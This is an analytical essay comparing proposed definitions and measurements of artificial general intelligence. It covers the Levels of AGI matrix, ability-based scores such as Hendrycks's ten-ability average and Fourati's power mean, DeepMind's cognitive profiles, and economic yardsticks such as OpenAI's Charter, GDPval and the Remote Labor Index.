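
Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks make up the test and whether any are compulsory. Whether Gato counts as narrow or general depends on both. If every general system must be able to learn new skills unaided, Gato is narrow whatever else it can do. If no task is compulsory, the result depends on the mix. Gato would do better than the chatbots of 2023 on a list made up mostly of Atari games and mazes, but worse on one made up mostly of writing letters, summaries and short programs.

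They chose not to propose a list themselves because they wanted people from other organisations and disciplines to help write it. They also thought no list could be complete, so they called for a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This makes it harder for a developer to train a system for the test, but an unchanged system could lose its grade when the test changes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that no fixed procedure governs such revisions, and that the choice of benchmarks and the certification of results remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework.

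Theorists have a way to avoid choosing tasks, which is to include all of them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, take inspiration from a measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is any environment that a computer could simulate, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward there. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. The weights also don't depend on what people care about, so a simple video game would probably count for far more than drafting a contract. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict the sum to tasks of present and future human interest, but then someone has to choose the tasks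 again.

Burnell and colleagues try to organise the choice of tasks using ten faculties from cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers could write tasks for each faculty, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026 they launched a hackathon on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, to get more tests written. Their framework paper illustrates the method with three hypothetical systems and doesn't rate any real ones.

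Burnell and colleagues imply a stricter rule than "most tasks". They hold that a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties has not matched the generality of human intelligence. Gato would fail that rule on language, memory and probably reasoning, and its Atari scores would not make up for those failures.

### Whether breadth alone is enough

The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models of the day, including GPT-4 and Claude, were already AGIs. According to Morris and colleagues, the two researchers treat generality as the key property. The models could discuss a wide range of topics, perform many kinds of tasks, work in several languages, handle more than one modality, and "learn" from instructions or a few examples. On this view, a model that makes mistakes is still a general intelligence, though an imperfect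 one, just as a person who is bad at arithmetic is still generally intelligent.

Morris and colleagues reply that generality must be paired with a measure of performance. In their view, a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably isn't yet general enough.

The reply is correct but incomplete. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig must also have a pass mark, though a lower one, or the rudimentary autocomplete program would be an AGI. Morris and colleagues classify Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI as Emerging AGI, so the two sides could agree about everything GPT-4 did and still disagree about what to call it. The name would matter in a contract that takes effect when AGI is achieved, because the contract would have taken effect by 2023 under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition but not if it required Competent AGI.

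Gato does not clearly qualify even under this breadth-first view. It handled more kinds of output than the chatbots did but lacked their range of conversation.

### Generality in degrees

The matrix divides performance into six levels but generality into two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasts of a system's impact depend on how general the system is. They propose five levels of generality, plus a level zero for systems that can do nothing.

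| Level | What the agent can do | Systems they rate |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one specific task, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a closely related set of tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Operate successfully in domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Operate successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains | none |
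| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task in every domain | none |

The objection is a fair criticism of the matrix, but less so of the definition behind it, because a range of tasks can be wider or narrower. The extra levels also help in deciding what rules an agent needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that a specialised agent needs rules written for its own field, while a general one needs rules that cover several fields because it may spread problems from one to another.

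Gato fits somewhere between G.2 and G.3. Its range of tasks points to G.3, because they are far more varied than a set of board games and require different abilities, such as captioning a photograph and balancing a pole. But the scale has no separate measure of skill. G.2 requires "mastery" and G.3 requires successful operation, and neither is defined by a score. If 50% of a specialist program's score counts as success, Gato belongs at G.3 with ChatGPT-3.5. If success means work that a person could rely on, Gato does not fit well anywhere on the scale, because it is too broad for G.1 and masters too few tasks for G.2.

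G.3 seems the better rating for Gato, though it reflects the variety of Gato's tasks much more than its skill at them. It places Gato above Waymo's car, which carries passengers through city traffic, so a regulator who used the generality scale alone would watch Gato more closely than the car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deal with this by separately rating an agent's effect on the world, its autonomy, and the complexity of its goals. The car scores higher than either chatbot for its effect on the world.

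Finer levels don't remove the need for a task list, either. To tell G.3 from G.4, someone has to count the domains of human thought and decide what counts as a majority. Combining the two schemes might work better. For each performance level, a developer could report the share of tasks on which its system reaches that level, so that lawmakers or the parties to a contract could choose their own cut-off. Morris and colleagues suggest something similar when they ask developers to describe a model's mixture of levels in its documentation.

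### Rating the systems of 2026

Morris and colleagues graded the chatbots Emerging in September 2023. They judged the models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, such as mathematics. The mathematics example is now out of date. Genewein and colleagues list AI results that include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. They also mention the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

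Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Allan Dafoe, both co-authors of *Levels of AGI*, use "AGI" to mean the Competent level. They still do not call current models AGI, describing them as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)". In the matrix, this places the models of late 2026 in the Emerging row of the general column, with narrow skills that reach the top row. They made this judgement while defining terms and did not base it on a test of most cognitive tasks.

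Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, show how a measured grade could change between models. They now describe a system's level as a floor of general ability, with spikes of greater skill above it. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 41% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning, where people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points:

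(41 − 64.2) ÷ 22.8 ≈ −1.02.

If human scores follow a bell curve, that is about the 15th percentile. On a mathematics competition, the same model scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average human participant, at about the 98th percentile. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on the visual puzzles, near the 68th percentile, and did slightly better at mathematics. If these two tests were the whole task list, the lower of the two grades would have risen from Emerging to Competent in one generation. But two tests are far too few for a grade, and the visual puzzle percentiles compare the models with ordinary people instead of skilled ones.

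The paper also gives a safety reason to track the floor. A biological attack or a complex cyberattack requires a combination of planning, reasoning and specialist knowledge, so a higher floor may make dangerous spikes more likely. This argument is plausible but untested. The paper also warns that a model with the right spikes could transform parts of society long before its floor is high enough for AGI.

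In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. The Society looked at results on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its goal without instructions. This is close to the general column's requirement that a system can learn new tasks. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone grading Astra on this test would have to specify which set-up counts, but the higher score is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models cannot learn anything new.

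Four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made a more careful case in a 2026 comment in the journal *Nature*. They spent about a year discussing the question across philosophy, linguistics and data science, according to Johnson, who reported on the comment for the University of California. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems now exist. They ask critics to compare machines with people fairly and to avoid human-centred bias. Comparison with people is a useful check on a grading scheme, since an ordinary person would also fail a test that demanded skilled performance in every profession. Morris and colleagues require the median skilled adult's level on most tasks, which few people could reach because the skilled adults differ from task to task.

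Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not by itself show general intelligence. Benchmarks test specific abilities under controlled conditions, and the original idea of AGI involved coping with much more than that. This objection is strong against anyone who points to a few high scores, but weaker against a large private test to which critics can add their own tasks. If a system kept passing such a test, the remaining doubt would be about how it thinks, which Morris and colleagues deliberately set aside.

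The 2023 evidence for the Emerging grade no longer describes the best models, which would now probably be graded Competent or better on much work with text and code. Whether that work makes up "most" cognitive tasks depends on the list of tasks used, which Morris and colleagues left to others to draw up.

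## Turning an uneven profile into one verdict

Even with an agreed list of tasks, someone has to decide how to combine the scores. That choice determines whether a system can make up for a missing ability by being very good at others.

Two imaginary systems take a test of ten abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. System A scores 30 on every ability. System B scores 100 on three abilities and 0 on the other seven.

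| Rule | A | B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 30 | 30 | tie |
| Number of abilities above 25 | 10 | 3 | A |
| Number of abilities above 50 | 0 | 3 | B |
| Weakest ability | 30 | 0 | A |
| Strongest ability | 30 | 100 | B |

None of these rules is wrong. B would be useless in a job that needs all ten abilities and ideal in one that needs only its best three. Counting the abilities that pass a set mark, as the Levels of AGI matrix does with tasks, can favour either system, depending on the mark. A regulator worried about a single dangerous skill might look only at each system's strongest ability, and would then worry more about B.

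A point adds the same amount to an average wherever a system earns it, so B's three perfect scores offset its seven zeros. Decision theorists call a rule that allows this compensatory.

If one system does at least as well as another on all ten abilities, any rule that rewards higher scores will rank it at least as high. The choice among such rules can reverse the order of two systems only when each scores higher than the other on at least one ability.

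### An average of ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, uses the average. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities and underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

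Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each a weight of 10%, so a system's total is the average of its ten scores.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
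| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 or 58 |

The current version of the paper reports GPT-5's total as both 57% and 58%. Its summary table gives the model 5 points for working memory, but the detailed scores add up to 4: two for text, one for images, one for linking different kinds of input and none for sound. The better-supported total is therefore 57%. About a third of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 came from handling images and sound, for which GPT-4 scored zero.

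Many of the test questions are easy for people. One reasoning question asks whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. A memory question asks about the plot of a film that the tester showed the system last weekend. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that both models scored zero on storing new memories because their weights stay frozen after training and they start afresh in every session. A long context window lets a model use a lot of text at once, but it doesn't replace memory that lasts for weeks or months.

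Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions so that testers can use the best tests available at the time. They expect different people to reach different scores and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. This approach is fine for research, but a developer and a regulator with opposed interests could easily disagree about the result.

The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability tested, and many university graduates would score lower. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

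Because no ability can earn more than 10 points, a system can reach 100% only with full marks on every ability. Requiring an average of 100% is therefore as strict as requiring full marks on the weakest ability, but any lower threshold is more forgiving when applied to the average. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no ability to store new memories, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

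### What newer models would change

The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Other test results suggest how a newer model's total might differ. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. This would not raise its total above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. Astra also came close to a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with its reasoning preserved between requests, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Even if that earned full marks for on-the-spot reasoning, it would raise GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60%.

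Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, 22 were in the three kinds of memory, 7 in speed and 6 in vision. A newer model could make historic discoveries in mathematics without gaining a point, but would gain up to 10 points for remembering last week's conversations. This scoring is reasonable for measuring how closely a system matches a person, but it makes the total a poor measure of danger. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could attack critical infrastructure, and note that such systems could arrive before AGI.

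Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary research and engineering will close most of the remaining gaps, and that only memory storage needs a breakthrough, perhaps on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When reposting *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja reported being more confident in this forecast because of the latest models. A 95% threshold would rule out a system with no memory storage, but a system with full marks on nine abilities and half marks on the tenth would score exactly 95%.

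### Penalising the weakest abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average because human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning requires working memory, for example, so a severe weakness in one ability should limit the whole system. Fourati proposes a more flexible rule, the power mean:

M_p = ((s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_n^p) ÷ n)^(1/p),

where s_1 to s_n are the scores and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses.

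At p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull almost to zero. As p goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. System A gets 30 at every value of p because all its scores are the same. System B gets 30 at p = 1, 9 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0. When p is above 1, the rule favours specialists, and B gets about 55 at p = 2.

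Choosing a single p would be arbitrary, so Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Their order cannot change because GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability.

GPT-5's zero for memory storage causes a difficulty. It would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other nine scores were, and a negative p would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces any zero with a tiny constant, one millionth, which one can think of as the least competence a test could detect. The constant has a large effect on the result. If full marks count as 1, GPT-5's other nine scores multiply to about 0.00907. With a floor of ε in place of the zero, the geometric mean is

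(0.00907 × ε)^(1/10).

On a scale from 0 to 1, a floor of one millionth gives 0.157, the published 16%, and a floor of one point out of 100 (ε = 0.01) gives 0.394, or 39%. Fourati's definition, however, puts scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where a floor of one millionth of a point would give only about 10%.

| GPT-5's score at | Floor of one millionth (published) | Floor of one point (recalculated) |
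|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 58% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 52% |
| p = 0 | 16% | 39% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 21% |
| p = −1 | 0% | 9% |
| average over p from −1 to 1 | 24% | 36% |

A floor of one point is at least as defensible as a floor of one millionth. Hendrycks and colleagues award marks in whole percentage points of the total, so the smallest step within an ability is 10 out of 100, which is too coarse to distinguish a true score of 0 from a score of 1, or probably even 4. The result also depends on the range of p. With the published floor, averaging over p from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 would raise GPT-5's score from 24% to about 46%.

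Fourati calls 24% an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence, because the ten ability scores are averages and a stricter rule would lower them too. For instance, taking a weighted geometric mean of the parts of GPT-5's on-the-spot reasoning score lowers it from 70 to 19. But one of those parts is a zero, and setting a minimum of one point for each part gives 48. The 24% is better read as one result from a wide range than as an upper bound.

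The constant also affects which improvements a developer would want to make. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 out of 100 on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would be three points higher, but its integrated score would rise from 24% to about 55%. The first of those 30 points would account for more than a third of the gain, so a developer judged by this rule would have a strong incentive to add a memory that barely worked.

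Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard collection of language tasks. This is weak evidence, because a different benchmark would have matched a different number. In Fourati's own data, for example, GPT-5.1 scored 94% on one set of mathematics problems and 1% on another.

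The general argument against averaging holds up better than the particular score. Fourati also applied the method to 17 benchmark results that Google had published for four models. The ordinary average puts GPT-5.1 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 58.2% to 56.5%, but the geometric mean puts Claude ahead, by about 42% to 40%. Neither model scored zero on anything, so the floor makes no difference. The reversal comes mainly from a test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. That gap would matter to a buyer who wanted an assistant to operate office software, but not to one who wanted help with mathematics.

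### A profile in place of a score

In DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues propose scoring an AI system separately on each of the ten faculties instead of giving it a single number. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with secondary schooling would do the same private tasks as the system, under the same conditions. Each score would be the percentage of these people the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues require some schooling because everyday work draws on knowledge that people usually acquire at school.

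A profile like this distinguishes system A from system B without any rule for adding up the ten results, and it shows a developer which weakness to work on. But testers still have to combine scores within each faculty. "Generation", for example, covers speech, text, movement and computer control, so they must decide how far fluent writing makes up for clumsy movement. Burnell and colleagues mention simple aggregation of task scores and item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from which questions a test-taker gets right and how hard they are, but don't settle on one.

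They also want every result to come with a measure of uncertainty. A badly worded prompt can change a score, a test may not measure the faculty it is named after, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. A law with a threshold at the 50th percentile would therefore have to specify how to treat a system whose plausible range runs from the 45th to the 55th.

A contract or law needs a yes or no, so someone has to turn the profile into a verdict. Burnell and colleagues describe some possible readings. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real-world work. They write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in it. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best human score because the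 uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

The claim about half of the sample is true for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, so people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. Each score then behaves like a separate random draw minus one draw shared by all ten. A person is below the median in all ten faculties when the shared draw is the largest of the eleven, which happens for 1 person in 11. A system just above every median would outperform only about 9% of people in all ten faculties. By the same reasoning, only about 9% of people would be above every median, so a law that required this of an AGI would set a standard that most people fail.

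Burnell and colleagues leave speed and propensities, such as a tendency to take risks, out of the profile and would assess them separately. They exclude speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues make it a tenth of their score. A safety regulator would need to know a system's propensities as well as its profile, because two systems with identical profiles could behave very differently.

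### Where Gato would lose points

Gato would probably score about 5% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, with a plausible range of 0% to 10%. These rough estimates are based on Reed and colleagues' description of Gato, not on test results.

| Ability | Estimate (out of 10) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0–1 | replies often superficial or wrong |
| Reading and writing | 0–1 | rudimentary dialogue |
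| Mathematics | 0 | no sign of the skill |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0–1 | follows simple instructions in grid worlds |
| Working memory | 0–1 | very short context window |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | weights fixed after training |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 0–1 | can name some objects, but unreliably |
| Visual processing | 0–1 | weak captions, cannot produce images |
| Auditory processing | 0 | no sound input |
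| Speed | 0–4 | fast reactions, if testers can explain the task |

Speed is the only ability on which Gato might beat GPT-5. GPT-5 scored zero on reaction time and on moving a pointer, while Gato controlled a robot arm 20 times a second. But the test's instructions are in words, and Gato would probably need fine-tuning to follow them.

Most of what Gato did well would add nothing to its score. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". This excludes Gato's control of a robot arm and arguably of simulated bodies. Its Atari play would count only to the extent that it involves general abilities such as quick reactions. Despite its 604 tasks, Gato would score about a fifth of what GPT-4 did, because those tasks used few of the ten abilities. Most of its scores would be close to zero, unlike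 those of system A, which has modest skill in everything.

Under DeepMind's framework, Gato would get some credit for movement, which counts as part of generation. Its generation result would depend on how testers combined above-average play on some Atari games with poor writing and unreliable block stacking. In most other faculties, Gato would probably be near the bottom of the human sample, since nearly any adult with a secondary education can hold a conversation, remember what happened yesterday and learn a simple game from an explanation.

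### Whether human tests fit machines

A more basic objection is that a theory of human test scores need not apply to machines. An IQ test is useful because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so an hour of puzzles can predict performance on work that the puzzles don't resemble. That pattern comes from studies of people, and a language model may get the same answers in another way, such as by having seen similar questions in training. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but could not form new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a working mathematician.

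A test can also measure a different ability in a machine than it does in a person. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people complete patterns of shapes. When the models received the same problems as text, their scores rose by 15 to 40 points and exceeded those of most people. Enlarging the grids of some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic also made models do much worse, though people would hardly notice the difference. The models seem to have struggled mostly with seeing the puzzles, not with reasoning about them.

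Poor vision can lower a model's score under several headings. GPT-5 lost 2 points on inferring rules from examples, 2 on visual reasoning and 3 on visual working memory. If one weakness in perception caused most of these losses, it affected the total more than Hendrycks and colleagues intended when they weighted every ability at 10%.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite some evidence that machine abilities also rise together: two studies from 2024 found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with training compute. This supports a general factor in machines, but it doesn't show that machine abilities fall into the same ten groups as human ones. The way Hendrycks and colleagues use the tests is a better defence of their framework. They usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having an ability, and they advise testers to rephrase questions in case a model has memorised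 the answers. The framework therefore seems more reliable for finding missing abilities than for confirming that a system has them. For example, a model that cannot recall yesterday's conversation lacks something important, whichever theory of intelligence is correct.

Majumdar objects to any human standard because people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools for "human-level" to have a fixed meaning, and because there is no agreed way to add up their abilities. Testing a defined sample of adults under defined conditions would largely answer the first objection but not the second. Even with scores for the whole sample, evaluators would still have to choose whether to use an average, a geometric mean or the weakest ability.

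The two frameworks also differ on whether a workaround counts as an ability. Suppose a chatbot saves notes after each conversation and searches them before the next. Hendrycks and colleagues regard reliance on external search as masking weak memory. Burnell and colleagues focus on what a system accomplishes, not how, and would test it with its built-in tools, so the same chatbot could do well on memory. Their approach seems better for a rule about what a product can do once it is on the market, because the notes let the product pursue a plan for weeks even if they don't count as memory.

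## Defining AGI by economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by performance at work, which a profile of mental abilities does not measure. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The meaning of "most economically valuable work" could therefore determine when OpenAI has to stop competing.

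### The wording of the Charter

"Outperform humans" is more definite here than in a general test of intelligence, because each kind of work has its own comparison group. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists several things OpenAI left open, including quality, supervision, cost and time. For example, it is unclear whether a system outperforms the median lawyer if it drafts better contracts at twenty times the price. Read strictly, "outperform" also excludes ties, so a machine exactly as good as people at everything would not qualify.

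OpenAI's definition refers to "systems" in the plural, so a thousand narrow programs, each the best at one job, might qualify together even if no single program had any breadth. OpenAI probably did not intend this reading.

"Economically valuable work" could mean only paid work, or it could include unpaid cooking and childcare at home. It could also include or exclude physical work. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not have robots in mind, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI wrote the Charter three years earlier. It is also unclear how much supervision "highly autonomous" allows.

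### "Most" of what?

A hypothetical economy has 100 workers in five occupations. They all work the same hours, and each worker divides those hours equally among the tasks of their job. A text-only AI system is better than people at some of these tasks.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly pay | Tasks | Physical tasks | Tasks the system does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 5 | $30 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
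| Bookkeeper | 10 | $30 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Software developer | 15 | $100 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Manager | 10 | $60 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Carer | 60 | $20 | 20 | 16 | 4 |

The system's share of the economy is as follows if we count each occupation where the system is better at more than half of the tasks.

| What one counts | All work | Without physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 60% | 80% |
| Tasks | 48% | 71% |
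| Hours | 41% | 79% |
| Wages | 54% | 72% |

If "most" means more than half, the system is an AGI by occupations and by wages, but not by tasks or by hours. Much of the disagreement comes from the carers, who work 60% of the hours but earn 32% of the wages. If physical tasks are excluded, the system is an AGI by every measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes a stricter threshold, common in forecasting and risk work, of more than 90% of economic roles, but none of the eight figures reaches it.

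Another problem with counting by wages is that the system can change them. If it makes programming cheap and developers' pay falls to $30 an hour, its share of all wages drops from 54% to 43%, and it no longer counts as an AGI because of its own success. Fixing wages and occupations at a base year avoids this, and the 90% threshold does so by referring to the roles of 2025.

### Able to do the work, or employed to do it

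A system may be able to do a job without being used for it. Morris and colleagues grade ability alone, because requiring actual use would introduce legal, social and ethical obstacles unrelated to the technology. The word "outperform" in OpenAI's definition also describes ability. But the phrase "economically valuable" makes it tempting to look for that value in employment or revenue figures, as in the reported $100 billion profit test in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

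Law, cost and custom can keep an AI system from being used for work it is able to do. A system might choose drugs better than a hospital's doctors, but the law may allow only a doctor to sign a prescription. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, is already too expensive to justify using for many tasks. Some parents will want a human teacher however good the software is, and firms take time to reorganise. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note in *GDPval*, an OpenAI paper, that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and conclude that adoption and GDP growth are late indicators of what AI can do.

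But slow adoption could also mean that AI systems lack the ability to do the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, suggest that the tests explain part of the gap between high scores and modest economic effects. Test designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Employment data doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Larger budgets for human freelancers who use AI are weak evidence of what the AI could do alone.

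Ability is a better basis for a safety duty than the work a system has already taken over, because a thief can copy the system, or its developer can lose control of it, before it has replaced any workers. But someone then has to measure ability without waiting for evidence from the market.

### Whether paid work measures intelligence

Morris and colleagues credit the Charter's definition with ignoring how a system works inside and offering something measurable. They mainly object that some tasks that take intelligence, such as making art or understanding other people's feelings, may have no well-defined economic value. They concede that the market may reward these indirectly, through book sales or a chief executive's success, but doubt that the market captures everything. Conversely, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that a machine can displace a worker through cost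 and scale without matching human thought, as a ticket machine does.

An economic test can also be too narrow in what it rewards. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn that into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues like the complex real-world task but worry about rewarding a system for profit alone.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the best defence of the economic yardstick. Electronic calculators replaced human calculators, but the machines could not learn other jobs as those people did. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having merely learned the jobs by rote, would probably have general skills and could take on new jobs as they appeared. On this argument, doing many kinds of paid work is evidence of general intelligence. The yardstick also measures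 AI's effect on people's livelihoods, which matters whether or not the AI is intelligent.

The argument holds only if the definition covers "all" economically valuable work, but the Charter requires only "most". A developer could reach 51% of that work by training a system on one large occupation after another. Such a system might be unable to do a job it wasn't trained for.

### GDPval: finished pieces of office work

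OpenAI built GDPval to measure economic ability directly. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

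Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. Each task calls for a finished product and often includes reference files. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quotation for a customer. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For the main results, other experts compared unlabelled products made by models and by people for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation.

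In the first results, from October 2025, the graders judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's products to be as good as the human expert's or better. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the top score was 74%, achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro with 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting also matched or beat the experts on most tasks, but with 50% wins and 21% ties. Graders agreed with one another in only 71% of comparisons, which suggests that their judgments of quality are partly a matter of taste.

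Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA, in which another AI model judges the responses. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 led the ranking in June 2026. But GDPval-AA compares models only with one another, so the ranking does not show whether any of them outperforms people.

GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations for which Patwardhan and colleagues calculated total wages. Because the graded set has five tasks from each, a small occupation counts as much as a large one. The tasks exclude manual work, proprietary software and communication with other people. The prompt supplies the full context, whereas in an office much of the effort can go into working out what the task is. The models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

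Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects will be concentrated in a few of them. Their test, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as cybersecurity, biology, chip design and AI that improves itself. Choosing fields by GDP share, as GDPval does, fits the Charter better, since "most" refers to the whole economy. A safety regulator would learn more from GDPx, which covers several skills that could be used to do great harm.

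### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 complete commissioned projects, most of which Mazeika and colleagues bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, based on photographs. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633.

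Three evaluators compare the AI's product with the human one and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's product as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
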